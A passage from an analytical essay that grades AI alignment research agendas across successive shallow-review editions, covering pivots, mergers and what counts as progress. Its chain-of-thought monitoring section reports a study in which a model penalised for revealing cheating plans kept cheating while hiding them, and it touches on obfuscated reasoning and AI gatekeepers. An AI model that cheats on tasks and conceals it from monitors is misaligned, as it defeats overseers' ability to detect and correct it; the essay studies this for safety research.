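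The note was accurate. Sam Eisenstat, who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI, appears in that edition under natural abstractions. In December 2024, Garrabrant, Eisenstat and others published a paper on factored space models, which builds on finite factored sets. Abram Demski, another former MIRI researcher, has continued to work on tiling agents. Arb Research still had active entries for agent foundations and tiling agents in the 2025 edition. MIRI also didn't drop every technical project in 2024. The reviewers credited a long corrigibility proposal to Max Harms, who was working there.

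Whether the closure counts against agent foundations depends on what the agenda was for. Supporters can point out that no theorem failed and nobody showed that the questions were confused. A critic can reply that the agenda was meant to help people align AI before it becomes dangerous, and that MIRI, which had more experience with this research than anyone, concluded it was too slow. The critic has a point about the odds of success by a given date. But MIRI's judgement depended heavily on how soon it expected dangerous AI, so someone who expects more time could accept everything MIRI learned about the research and still fund it.

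Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic Agenda continued after MIRI's support ended. By 2024, the reviewers no longer listed MIRI among the agenda's funders and instead named EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the British research agency ARIA.

### ARC Theory: a quiet year before five outputs

ARC Theory is the theoretical team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. Its original aim was to get an AI to honestly report what it knows, even when the AI has an incentive to hide it. This problem is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

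In 2023, Leech wrote "Nothing public" under outputs and quoted the team's explanation that it was trying to develop a framework for "formal heuristic arguments". A heuristic argument is something like a proof that can be wrong. It uses a neural network's structure to give a best guess about how the network will behave, rather than establishing that it will always behave in a certain way, and the guess can change when someone finds a new argument. If this worked, people could use it to notice when a model produced an answer for an unusual reason.

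The silence was shorter than it appears in the entry. ARC published a long paper introducing heuristic arguments in November 2022, about a year before Leech's review. A reader who looked only at 2023 would miss that paper.

The 2024 reviewers listed five outputs and $1.7 million in publicly announced funding. Two of the outputs deal with rare events, which show why the team wants something better than testing. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a trillion, a billion random tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. A method based on the model's internals could in principle estimate that risk before the event occurs.

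A third output proposes that a good heuristic estimator's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates it predicts it will give after considering more arguments. If the estimator can predict that its estimate will rise, the estimate should already be higher. Christiano co-wrote this work, although he had left by then and is listed in the 2024 edition under the US AI Safety Institute. This suggests that at least some of the work was done during the quiet period.

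ARC has kept publishing accounts of its progress. In late 2025, ARC researcher Eric Neyman wrote that the team was making faster conceptual and theoretical progress than at any time since he first joined as an intern in 2022. He attributed most of this to a more specific goal, estimating a network's average output more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters (adjustable numbers) that nobody had fully explained.

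ARC Theory is best classed as "live, aim not met". Its members' report of faster progress carries some weight because they have a concrete goal that could show them to be wrong. But the newest language models have many billions of parameters, and AlgZoo exists because the team's methods can still fail on networks with a few hundred. Neither the quiet year in 2023 nor the five outputs in 2024 is good evidence of whether the agenda has failed or is close to succeeding.

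### QACI: one post and a confusing budget

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) is an attempt to give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics. Leake worries that a goal made of human concepts, such as "wellbeing", would break as the AI learned more and changed how it described the world.

The proposal starts with a real event in which a researcher receives a question as a piece of data, works on it for a fixed interval, and leaves an answer as another piece of data. The formal goal picks out both pieces in a mathematical description of the world, then refers to the answer the researcher would have left if the question had been different. By chaining many such hypothetical questions, the researcher could in effect work out what the AI's goal ought to be, and the AI would have to pursue that goal. The second step in Leake's theory of change is at least as hard.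 After finding a goal that would lead an AI with unlimited computing power to act well, someone has to design a real AI that acts well enough with limited computing power.

The two editions seem to show the agenda shrinking, but the comparison is shakier than it looks.

| Field | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| People | Tamsin Leake | Tamsin Leake, Julia Persson |
| Estimated FTEs | "3?" | 1–10 |
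| Outputs | The agenda post | One post, on epistemic states as a possible "benign prior" |
| Money | $438,000+ | $55,000 |

The funding figures can't show a decline, despite the large gap between them. Leech recorded "resources" in 2023, while the 2024 team recorded publicly announced funding for 2023–4. Both name the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the source. The later figure is far smaller even though its period includes 2023, so the reviewers must have counted different grants or counted them differently. The staff estimate can't show a decline either, because a range of 1–10 includes 3.

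Criticism of QACI became harder to find as well. A reader told the 2024 reviewers that their link to a critique no longer worked and that its author seemed to have deleted it. The entry now reads "none found", even though at least one critique had been written.

That leaves one post in a year from an agenda with an extremely ambitious aim. This was enough to keep QACI active under the 2024 rule, but a similar agenda whose post was delayed would have gone onto the no-outputs list. Neither status shows how close Leake had come to a working formal goal. The 2024 entry also can't show whether anyone is still working on QACI in 2026. A grader would need newer evidence, such as a later post by Leake or Persson, or a statement from them that they had stopped.

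### The sharp left turn group: live on paper after a post-mortem

The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a possible point in AI development when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. A small group at MIRI, including Vivek Hebbar, Thomas Kwa and Peter Barnett, set out to describe how this would happen. According to the 2023 edition, the project became a search for "fundamental insights about idealized forms of consequentialist cognition", meaning how an ideal agent would choose actions based on their expected results.

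In October 2023 several members published a long discussion of the project and its problems. Leech labelled it "postmortem" and listed it as the group's only output, but he still gave the group a live entry as "The ronin sharp left turn crew", after the masterless samurai. He estimated its staff at "2?", named the three researchers as having worked on it "in the past", and listed $269,200 for Hebbar. He also put "MIRI youngbloods (see Hebbar)" in the Graveyard, so the same people seem to appear twice in one edition, as a MIRI team that had ended and as independent researchers who might continue.

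One member corrected the entry in the comments. It had apparently credited the group with work on "catastrophic Goodhart", the problem that an AI can do terribly at what people really care about when it strongly optimises an imperfect measure of it. The member explained that a subproblem of the group's project had inspired this work but it wasn't part of the project. MIRI hadn't funded it either; the member had cut their MIRI hours to do it, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it several months later. Leech's edition now lists the work under "Understanding optimisation".

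That small correction changes the grade, because it leaves an account of what went wrong as the only output credited to the group. Including the Goodhart work would have made the group look as if it had produced a technical result while working toward a larger aim. The correction is more believable because the member had no obvious reason to make the group look less productive.

The 2024 edition has no live entry for the group, and its members have since moved to other work. Hebbar went to Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. Kwa joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and was lead author of its 2025 paper on the length of tasks they can complete. Barnett works on AI governance at MIRI. These moves are good evidence that the original project is over, and better than the missing entry. They don't show that the question was bad, because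 people also leave a project because of its management or to do something more useful.

### How much a silent year shows

Bayes' rule gives a way to reason about silence:

P(stopped | silent) = P(silent | stopped) × P(stopped) / P(silent)

Suppose a funder who hasn't yet looked for outputs thinks there is a 30% chance that an agenda has stopped. Suppose also that a stopped agenda has no outputs in 95% of years, since a delayed paper occasionally appears, and that a live theoretical agenda has none in 30% of years. With these invented numbers, a silent year should raise the funder's estimate to about 58%. For an experimental team that would be silent in only 5% of years if it were still working, the estimate should rise to about 89%.

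A second silent year would raise the estimate for the theoretical agenda to about 81% if the two years were independent, but they often aren't, because a team that is stuck on a long proof this year will probably be stuck on it next year too. If a live agenda that was silent once has a 90% chance of being silent again, the second year barely changes the estimate, leaving it at about 59%.

Reviewers also miss things, as they did with Byrnes's entry in 2024, so an agenda can look inactive when it isn't. In 2023 Leech initially wrote that it was unclear whether anyone was still doing much manual reverse engineering of neural networks. A researcher who had just spent a training programme in a group doing that work told him otherwise, and he added the note "alive and well" with three new papers. Reviewers are most likely to make these errors about researchers they have few connections to, and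 those researchers are also less likely to see the list and correct it.

Reported funding is weaker evidence of ongoing work than it seems. In the comments on the 2023 edition, a researcher wrote that the review credited them with $68,000 from Lightspeed Grants, though Lightspeed had turned them down and they had received nothing. Another commenter had heard that the recommendations went online before Lightspeed was ready. The researcher later reported that Lightspeed had reversed its decision and planned to pay. Hebbar's $269,200 was also a Lightspeed grant, so the figure alone doesn't show that he had received the money, let alone that he was spending it on the sharp left turn.

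Each explanation for silence does leave some traces that a reviewer can look for:

- If the approach failed, the researchers may publish a post-mortem or explain which step didn't work. A vague change of priorities is weaker evidence.
- If they are working in private, they may have announced a secrecy policy in advance, as MIRI did. They should still be able to confirm that the work continues, even if they won't describe it.
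- If money ran out, there should be an expired grant, a failed application or a public appeal for funds, and the researchers should usually want to resume.
- If a proof is taking a long time, they can often name the missing step or publish partial results. ARC Theory could at least say what framework it was trying to build.
- If the reviewers missed something, the researchers can point to an output with a date on it.

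The easiest way to find out why an agenda has gone quiet is to ask its researchers, as Arb Research did for the 2025 edition. Researchers have an incentive to describe a stalled project as ongoing, particularly if they hope for another grant, so a reviewer should also ask what they have done in the past six months and what they now spend most of their time on. A Graveyard entry would be more useful if it recorded the answers, who gave them, and the date of the agenda's last output.

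## Renaming, merging and changing course

An agenda can also disappear from a list while its researchers keep working. They may have renamed it or changed their method, or the reviewers may have merged it into a related entry. A grader then has to decide whether the later work counts towards the original aim. For example, a team that set out to explain how AI systems acquire values may now publish good papers on editing neural networks. The team is productive, but it may be no closer to an explanation.

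### Four tests of sameness

Suppose an agenda appears in one edition and something similar appears in the next. A reader can compare the two entries in four ways:

- People: does at least one researcher from the old entry appear in the new one?
- Question: are they trying to find out or build the same thing?
- Method: are they going about it in the same way?
- Theory of change: do they give the same reason why success would make AI safer?

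Agendas grow, so an addition shouldn't count as a change, but a replacement should. Under a strict test, an agenda is the same only if it meets all four criteria. Under a loose test, it is the same if someone who knew the old entry would recognise the new one as continuing the same work.

An agenda can keep the same question while the people listed under it change. "Understanding optimisation" seeks a formal definition of "optimisation power" and tools to track it. In 2023 Leech listed Alex Altair, Jacob Hilton and Thomas Kwa under this agenda. The 2024 reviewers kept the summary almost word for word but listed Alex Flint, Guillaume Corlouer and Nicolas Macé instead. By then Altair had his own entry and Hilton appeared under ARC Theory. If Altair had promised a definition in 2023, Flint would not have been responsible for delivering it in 2024.

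New wording can also suggest a change of plan where there may have been none, because reviewers write much of it. Leech's 2023 explanation of the point of natural abstractions was roughly that if many kinds of mind do learn similar concepts, people needn't worry about whether an AI will know what they mean by love. In 2024 the stated theory of change was to find all the abstractions in a computation, translate them into readable language, pick out important ones such as deception, and intervene when a model uses them. That text is nearly identical to what Leech wrote in 2023 for a different agenda, causal abstractions, for which he had named other researchers. The reviewers may have just moved a paragraph, so the new wording is weak evidence that John Wentworth changed his mind.

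For this reason, what researchers published is usually better evidence of a change than the reviewers' summary of their reasons.

### Shard theory

Shard theory is an account of how values form in a mind that learns from rewards. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, such as a pull towards sweets when sweets are nearby. According to the theory, a trained AI would act on a collection of shards that past rewards had strengthened, rather than simply pursue reward. Some of these shards might be friendly to humans.

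Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, described a group of four to six people who had started that spring. The group wanted to find patterns in the values that emerge from existing training setups and from human development, then turn those patterns into quantitative rules. The aim was demanding, and it could fail visibly, because a researcher could use such rules to predict a system's values from its training and then check the prediction.

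By 2023 the group had moved towards experiments, and Leech described its output that year as "really solid empirical stuff". In 2024 the reviewers changed the heading to "(Descendents of) shard theory" and called the work "now more of an empirical ML agenda". Both researchers Leech had named, including Quintin Pope, were still listed, along with four new people. The theory of change was still to look for training methods that make human-friendly shards more influential.

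Gradient routing, one of the 2024 outputs, shows how far the method had moved. It controls which parts of a neural network learn from which data during training, so researchers can confine an unwanted ability to one part and then delete that part. The technique may prove very useful, but it would work just as well if shard theory were false, so its success is hardly evidence for the theory.

The 2025 edition has no heading for shard theory. Arb Research lists one of the two original researchers, along with Alex Cloud, who worked on gradient routing, under "inoculation prompting". This method involves asking a model for mildly bad behaviour during training so that it doesn't learn to behave badly in general. The work arguably still reflects the original interest in how training shapes values, but nobody has published the quantitative rules. A fair grade would be "changed course, original aim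 not met", regardless of the quality of the later work.

### Guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's programme

In 2023 Leech listed separately two agendas that relied on formal verification, mathematically proving that a system meets a specification. In David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, AI would help build a detailed simulation of the world that people could understand. People would state their preferences about its future states, and a verifier would check that the AI's plans respected them. In the other agenda, provably safe systems, Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark wanted to require an AI to supply a safety proof with every action it recommended. A machine would check the proof before allowing the action.

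Leech wrote that he hoped the two agendas would merge, and they did. In May 2024 Dalrymple, Omohundro, Tegmark and others published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes a family of approaches that combine a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. The 2024 reviewers replaced the two entries with one, which they called "a multi-team agenda with some big differences". They estimated its staff at 10–50 FTEs, whereas Leech had guessed five for one of the earlier entries and one for the other.

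When two different agendas merge, they can't both pass the strict test. If the Open Agency Architecture and provably safe systems were each the same agenda as guaranteed safe AI, they would also be the same as each other, but they were different agendas. Both still pass the loose test easily.

Much of the money comes from ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses scientific models of the world and mathematical proofs to check what other AI systems do. It seeks quantitative guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the chance of harm. ARIA also wants to show that systems built this way are useful where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in energy networks.

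In two respects, this aim is more modest than the one Leech recorded. Nora Ammann, who has worked on the programme, told the 2024 reviewers that she would rather the specification define which states are unsafe, and that she doesn't usually think of it as people's preferences about the future. She contrasted this approach with "ambitious intent alignment". The reviewers also noted that verification is often less strict than formal proof and may involve probabilistic checking.

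Lowering an aim like this can be sensible, because it is much easier for people to agree that a power grid shouldn't fail than to write down everything they want from the future. But a system that avoids every state on the list could still do something terrible that nobody thought to list, and any guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of the world behind it. Success on the new aim therefore wouldn't show that the 2023 plan could have worked.

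The 2025 edition partly undoes the merger. In 2024 Arb Research listed Yoshua Bengio first among the researchers under guaranteed safe AI, with his "AI Scientist" proposal as a related item. In 2025 it gave "Scientist AI" its own entry, for powerful models that explain the world without acting in it. The remaining guaranteed safe AI entry aims to get trustworthy outputs from AI systems that people can't fully trust, and to build gatekeepers that let only provably safe actions through.

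Merging also makes criticism harder to answer. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* included a comment by the researcher Adam Gleave, who doubted that the ambitious versions of guaranteed safe AI were tractable and felt that the more tractable work was "brushing the hard parts of the safety problem under the rug". A reader asked the reviewers to remove the comment because Gleave gave no detailed reasons. They kept it and recorded the objection in a footnote. Gleave offers little argument, but he does identify a real risk for graders. If someone built a verified controller for one small machine, people could credit that success to all of guaranteed safe AI, including the versions that nobody has shown to be possible.

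### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture has changed direction more than once. In 2022 Larsen and Lifland described it as working on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a neural network) and on automating alignment research with language models. It acted as if transformative AI might be five to ten years away, and it deliberately made bets that didn't depend on each other.

By the 2023 edition, its entry was about cognitive emulation. The idea is to restrict AI systems to partial copies of human reasoning, because a system that thinks as people do shouldn't go to inhuman extremes. In Leech's theory of change, a limited AI of this kind would help people against more dangerous systems, and its existence would make it politically easier to ban AI without such limits.

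In 2024 the entry was called "Cognitive Software". According to the reviewers, Conjecture planned to make tools for writing and running "cognitive programs", combine these into large systems, and "finally" emulate part of human reasoning. Emulation, which had been the whole agenda in 2023, was now Phase 5 of the company's roadmap. Conjecture had released a programming language called Tactics.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour led both versions of the agenda, but the method changed. The theory of change did too, because the entry no longer includes the political argument. Conjecture was still interested in politics, as the same edition lists its long manifesto, *The Compendium*, among the year's notable publications. The company seems to have separated its political case from its engineering.

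The new order makes good engineering sense because programmers need a language before they can write large programs in it. It also postpones testing the hardest claim, that an AI can be both powerful and limited to human-like reasoning, since a working programming language doesn't test that. Arb Research has no heading for cognitive emulation or cognitive software in 2025, so no later entry shows whether Conjecture tested the claim.

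### Amplification, debate and impact measures

Some notes in the 2023 Graveyard point readers from a retired name to its replacement, which is often less definite than the original.

For iterated amplification, Leech pointed to critiques and recursive reward modelling. Elsewhere in the same edition he wrote that recursive reward modelling was "supposedly not dead" and would be one of the tools that OpenAI's Superalignment team built. After OpenAI closed the team, the 2024 reviewers kept the sentence but changed "Superalignment" to "OpenAI". The 2025 edition has no heading for it. Somebody could say at each step that the idea lived on, but nobody reported whether it had worked.

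The 2024 reviewers saw a possible comeback for amplification, which depends on "factored cognition", the idea that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. When OpenAI's o1 model improved by working through problems in long chains of reasoning, the reviewers asked if this was "the revenge of factored cognition". This is a resemblance at most, because amplification was supposed to keep an AI aligned as it became more capable, and o1's better scores don't show that long chains of reasoning do this.

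Debate had the opposite history. Leech put it in the Graveyard under its old name, although in the same edition he described live work by Anthropic and New York University as "debate 2.0". In 2025 Arb Research restored the original name, listing six outputs and repeating the original argument that it should ultimately be easier to argue convincingly for true claims than for false ones, so people could get reliable work out of debaters they don't trust. Debate therefore counts as the same agenda before and after the Graveyard listing, because its question and theory of change stayed the same.

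An impact measure is a penalty for side effects. A robot told to fetch a box might knock over a vase, and nobody can list every possible side effect in advance, so the penalty is meant to discourage large changes of any kind. One version penalises changes in the robot's ability to achieve other goals. Gaining power is such a change, which is why Leech wrote that impact measures had become "power aversion".

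In another appendix, Leech describes power aversion as a project of the Center for AI Safety and ends his note with "Present state of research unknown." In the same appendix, he lists a researcher, McIlrath, under "side effects and human-aware AI". So in 2023 he knew of somebody working on the problem under its old name, side effects, but didn't know whether anybody was working on it under its new name, power aversion.

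### From externalised reasoning to chain-of-thought monitoring

In 2022 Larsen and Lifland described externalised reasoning oversight as roughly one person's summer project, though others were trying similar things. The next year Leech listed it under Anthropic, with Tamera Lanham and Ansh Radhakrishnan. If a model's written reasoning seemed dangerous, they would either penalise the reasoning or discard the model. In 2024 the project had no known outputs, but the idea behind it was spreading quickly.

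One of their 2023 papers tested whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning or cut it short, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks, and on most of them the reasoning of larger models was less faithful. This was a problem for a plan to supervise very capable systems by reading their reasoning.

In 2024 the reviewers added a live entry on "faithful CoT" (chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). It described a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project to have one model reason and another write the answer that users see. Developers could then train the second model to sound good without rewarding the first for hiding anything. Another step would reword the reasoning to destroy any code hidden in the wording.

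The two proposals conflict over whether to optimise a model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers had suggested penalising dangerous-seeming thoughts, while Kokotajlo wanted developers to leave the reasoning unoptimised so that it stayed informative. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a relevant experiment, in which they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat on its tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

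By the end of 2025, "chain of thought monitoring" had 17 outputs. Arb Research named Baker and more than a dozen others, but not Lanham or Radhakrishnan. The method's theory of change includes a warning that monitoring depends on the reasoning staying faithful and not becoming obfuscated "under optimization pressure".

The question behind Anthropic's agenda survived, and so did most of its theory of change, but the people changed and the field reversed part of the method. Most interestingly, many more people took up the agenda's central idea after correcting a mistake. A strict grader would be correct to say that the agenda ended after 2023, but would miss this.

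### Eighteen theory agendas, two years later

Of the 18 entries in the theory section of the 2023 edition, 15 have a recognisable successor among the live entries of 2024. There are 14 successors, because the Open Agency Architecture and provably safe systems share one. The reviewers moved guaranteed safe AI out of the theory section to the section on controlling models, and Conjecture's work to a new section called "Safety by design", so comparing only the theory sections would wrongly suggest that both had ended.

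The table uses all four tests for 2024. For 2025, it uses a simpler comparison of headings and summaries to check whether the agenda kept its name and whether its question is still recognisable under any heading.

| Theory entry in 2023 | Successor in 2024 | Nearest heading in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-Theoretic Agenda | Passes all four | Same name |
| Open Agency Architecture | Loose only: merged | Guaranteed-Safe AI |
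| Provably safe systems | Loose only: merged | Guaranteed-Safe AI |
| Cognitive emulation | Loose only: new method and theory of change | None |
| QACI | Passes all four | None |
| Causal foundations | Loose only: new theory of change | None |
| Hierarchical agency | Passes all four | None, or "Aligning what?" |
| Sharp left turn group | None | None |
| Shard theory | Loose only: new method | None |
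| Boundaries | Passes all four | None |
| Disempowerment formalism | None | None |
| Performative prediction | None | None |
| Understanding optimisation | Loose only: new people | Agent foundations |
| Behavior alignment theory | Passes all four | Same name |
| ARC Theory | Loose only: new question and theory of change | Heuristic explanations |
| Natural abstractions | Loose; strict result doubtful | Same name |
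| Center on Long-Term Risk | Passes all four | Theory for aligning multiple AIs |
| FOCAL | Passes all four | Theory for aligning multiple AIs |
| **Strict total** | **7 of 18** | **3 of 18** |
| **Loose total** | **15 of 18** | **9 of 18** |

Several of these judgements could reasonably go the other way. Natural abstractions would bring the strict total for 2024 to eight if the reviewers did just reuse an old paragraph. Behavior alignment theory, which uses formal models to predict how powerful AI systems would behave, meets the criterion on people only because Michael Cohen is listed in both years, and most of the other names differ. Arb Research's summary of "Aligning what?" mentions "drives within one AI", which is close enough to hierarchical agency, the study of how agents combine into larger agents, that a generous grader could raise the loose total for 2025 to ten.

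The reviewers themselves recorded a change of purpose in causal foundations research, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to understand agents. In 2023 the purpose was to design environments in which an AI has no incentive to defect against people. The 2024 reviewers wrote that this was "originally" the purpose, but didn't say what had replaced it. The year's outputs included a paper on measuring how goal-directed a system is. Measuring this may well be useful, but it is a different goal from removing bad incentives.

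A missing successor is also weak evidence that work stopped. Performative prediction concerns forecasts that change the thing they predict, which could give an AI an incentive to manipulate the world to make its forecasts come true. Rubi Hudson, the only researcher Leech named, wanted to remove this incentive by scoring several predictors together. Hudson posted a paper developing that idea at the end of December 2024, probably too late for that year's review.

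The 2025 figures need even more caution. The Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL lost the headings that carried their names when Arb Research sorted agendas by type of solution. The edition also ends with a list of active organisations for which Arb Research knew of no public outputs. Some of the drop from 15 to nine therefore comes from how the team arranged the list, and the eight or nine missing headings don't show how many agendas ended.

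### Leech's expectation for 2028

Leech wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in his first five years in the field. In a footnote, he made an exception for very vague descriptions such as "ontology identification" and said he would check in 2028 whether the turnover had been total again. He suspected that "a couple" of agendas would last this time.

"Completely" was too strong even for the first five years. Vanessa Kosoy published the Learning-Theoretic Agenda in the summer of 2018. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Larsen and Lifland date to 2016, were working on reward learning before Leech arrived, and he wrote that they were "still looking at" it.

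His expectation that "a couple" would be left in 2028 is vague, but the count suggests it was reasonable, because it falls between the results of the two tests. If agendas keep disappearing at the average rate of the first two years, about three of the 18 will still be recognisable after five years under the loose test. Under the same-name test, the figure is about 0.2, so probably none will be left.

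This projection probably exaggerates the losses. The agendas that vanish first tend to be fragile, often with a single researcher and a small grant, so those that have lasted two years should be more likely than average to survive. Kosoy's has already lasted eight. Leech was also talking about all live agendas, not just the theory section of his list. It would be surprising if fewer than two survived on any reasonable test.

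The result in 2028 will depend heavily on which test people choose. After one year, the same 18 agendas show 39% continuity under one test and 83% under another. Someone could cite the first number to argue that the field never sticks with anything, or the second to argue that it steadily accumulates knowledge. Neither number measures whether the changes were improvements.

### Learning from evidence or escaping a test

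There are strong reasons to expect many pivots. When Leech started, people warned him that the field was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers hadn't yet agreed on its basic questions and methods. Most early ideas in such a field are likely to fail. AI systems have also changed enormously since 2018, and a researcher who ignored language models to keep to an old plan would deserve criticism. Conjecture's strategy of unrelated bets only makes sense if the company drops most of them.

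The same behaviour can also protect researchers from being shown wrong, because someone who replaces a ten-year aim every two years never reaches the point where others could call it a failure. Researchers needn't be dishonest to do this, since early work is exciting, the difficult step keeps getting closer, and a new idea is easier to fund than the fourth year of an old one. If everybody moves on before the difficult step, the field will have many retired agendas and very few results about whether they could have worked.

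The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos suggested a way to tell the two cases apart. He called a research programme "progressive" if its revised versions predict something new and some of those predictions come true, and "degenerating" if its supporters revise it only to explain away earlier disappointments.

Chain-of-thought monitoring does well by this standard. Kokotajlo's version implied that punishing a model for bad thoughts would teach it to hide them, and Baker's team observed this. The goal of guaranteed safe AI has become more modest, but a numerical guarantee is still a claim that events can contradict. Shard theory is harder to judge because its researchers' move to experiments led to more tests of new techniques, but no decisive test of the original claim about how values form.

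In 2023 and 2024, the natural abstractions agenda was to "check the hypothesis" that many minds use similar abstractions. Arb Research says the 2025 aim is to "develop a theory of concepts", including how different collections of concepts could be translated into each other. This change is worrying because developing a theory can go on indefinitely, without the clear chance of failure that comes with checking a hypothesis. But the 2025 wording is again a reviewer's summary, covering ten outputs, so it would be unfair to accuse Wentworth of avoiding a test on this basis.

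A short record written at the time of the change would settle many of these cases. It would need to contain:

- the old aim, in the researchers' own words, with its date;
- what changed their minds, with a link to the result or argument if it is public;
- whether they now think the old claim is false, true, too hard to settle or no longer important;
- what would make them give up the new aim, and by when.

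The reviews record some changes of course, but only partially. The 2024 reviewers wrote that a small interpretability group was "now focusing on" detecting dishonesty in language models and had previously worked on a different kind of interpretability. They gave no reason for the change. In 2023 Leech wrote that "a pivot/spinoff of some sort happened" when most of the staff of Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to supervise AI reasoning, moved to a new company called Elicit. He added "details unclear".

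Researchers could still write a flattering account of a pivot afterwards, so it is better evidence of learning if they had already published the condition that made them change course. A critic's view also helps, particularly if the critic predicted the problem and agrees that the new version avoids it.

When no such record exists, a grader can still avoid the worst errors by grading the old and new aims separately. The grader will often have to mark the old aim "dropped, reason unknown". The new aim starts on the day the researchers announced it, and results achieved under it count as delivery of the old aim only if they answer the old question.

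## Outputs, results and meeting a stated aim

Once a grader knows which aim to grade, they have to decide what would count as meeting it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* warns that "activity is not the same as progress". It describes itself as "an exercise in quantity", says it doesn't comment on quality, and leaves readers to judge whether the work helps.

Readers needed the warning because almost anything can count as an output. For Alex Altair's agenda, the same reviewers wrote "mostly exposition but it's early days" in the outputs field. The ten outputs that Arb Research credits to agent foundations in 2025 include a retrospective on a fellowship and an essay on whether the field is really mathematics or science. Under Google DeepMind, Arb Research lists a report in which the company's interpretability researchers got negative results from a popular method and decided to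 give it lower priority. That report helped the field, but counting outputs doesn't distinguish it from a success.

### Four levels of progress

A grader can ask how far a piece of work has got on the way from a publication to safer AI.

| Level | What has happened | Evidence a grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Somebody released a paper, post or tool | A dated link |
| Solved | The work answers a question that somebody had already stated | The earlier statement of the question, and a proof or experiment that other people have checked |
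| Used | People outside the original group rely on the answer | A later result that would be harder to get without it |
| Advanced | The next step in the theory of change has become easier | Somebody taking that step, or a clear account of why they now could |

Work doesn't always pass through these levels in order. Gradient routing may be useful to many people even though it didn't answer shard theory's original question. A citation is weaker evidence than use, since researchers often cite a paper only to acknowledge it.

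A negative answer can be an output, a result and a way to meet a stated aim. The theory of change for agent foundations includes finding impossibility results, so a proof that some kind of safe agent can't exist would advance the agenda, even if it disappointed people who had hoped to build that agent.

The five cases below come from theory, where the gap between solving a problem and making AI safer is usually widest.

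### Logical induction

People often have to judge mathematical claims that they can't yet prove. Standard probability theory is little help, because it assumes that anyone who accepts some axioms already knows everything that follows from them, so the only probabilities it allows for a claim about a distant digit of pi are 0 and 1. An AI that reasons about its own code faces the same problem, because it has to guess what the code will do before running it. MIRI called this problem logical uncertainty and included it in its 2014 research agenda.

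In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published *Logical Induction*, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The reasoner meets the "logical induction criterion" if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

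Suppose a simple pattern produces an endless list of true statements, and the reasoner keeps pricing each new one at 50 cents. A trader who notices the pattern can buy a share, wait for a proof, collect the dollar and buy another. The trader's profits have no limit, so this reasoner fails the criterion. To meet it, the reasoner has to raise its prices towards $1, even for statements it hasn't had time to prove. Claims that some very distant digit of pi is a 7 probably have no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, so their prices should settle near 10 cents.

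Garrabrant and his colleagues also proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. Each day their algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and finds prices at which all their trades together make almost no profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The criterion implies many other desirable properties. For example, the probabilities of a reasoner that meets it become consistent with each other in the long run, and the reasoner learns what its own probabilities are while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

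This is a clear case of a solved problem, within limits. The guarantees hold eventually, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to run on anything interesting. It also doesn't specify how an agent should act on its beliefs.

Other researchers have used the idea to work on that last gap. *Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, develops a related theory of how an agent with limited computing power should make choices. Gavin Leech listed it among FOCAL's outputs for 2023. Demski worked at MIRI, so the work wasn't wholly independent, but Conitzer leads a separate academic group.

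There is much less evidence that logical induction advanced its theory of change. MIRI hoped understanding this kind of reasoning would help people build AI they could trust to reason about itself. Today's language models also make guesses about unproven mathematics, but their developers didn't build them on this theory. An admirer could say the theory will matter later, when people need guarantees about such guesses. Open Philanthropy took a favourable view of the paper when it funded MIRI, but a funder's approval doesn't show that anyone has taken the next step towards such AI.

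*Appendices to the live agendas*, the companion to the 2023 shallow review, lists "Logical inductors" in its Graveyard, between market-making and impact measures, without noting that the researchers had got their main result. A reader who had never heard of the 2016 paper would naturally assume, wrongly, that the idea had failed.

### The Learning-Theoretic Agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's plan for a theory of agents has a much larger aim. When she set it out in 2018, she wanted the theory to let people state alignment problems in the language of learning theory, the study of how well a learner is guaranteed to perform. She hoped people could eventually use the theory to quantify the risk from an AI system.

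One obstacle she described is that the usual guarantees for a Bayesian agent assume the truth is among its starting hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world can't meet this condition, because a complete description of the world would have to include the agent and everything else of comparable complexity. Learning theorists call this problem non-realizability.

From 2020 Kosoy and Diffractor developed an answer, infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability to every possible outcome. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a whole set of such probability distributions, and the agent doesn't have to say which of them is correct. It chooses the policy that does best in the worst case:

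best policy = argmax over π of [ min over μ in H of E(U | μ, π) ]

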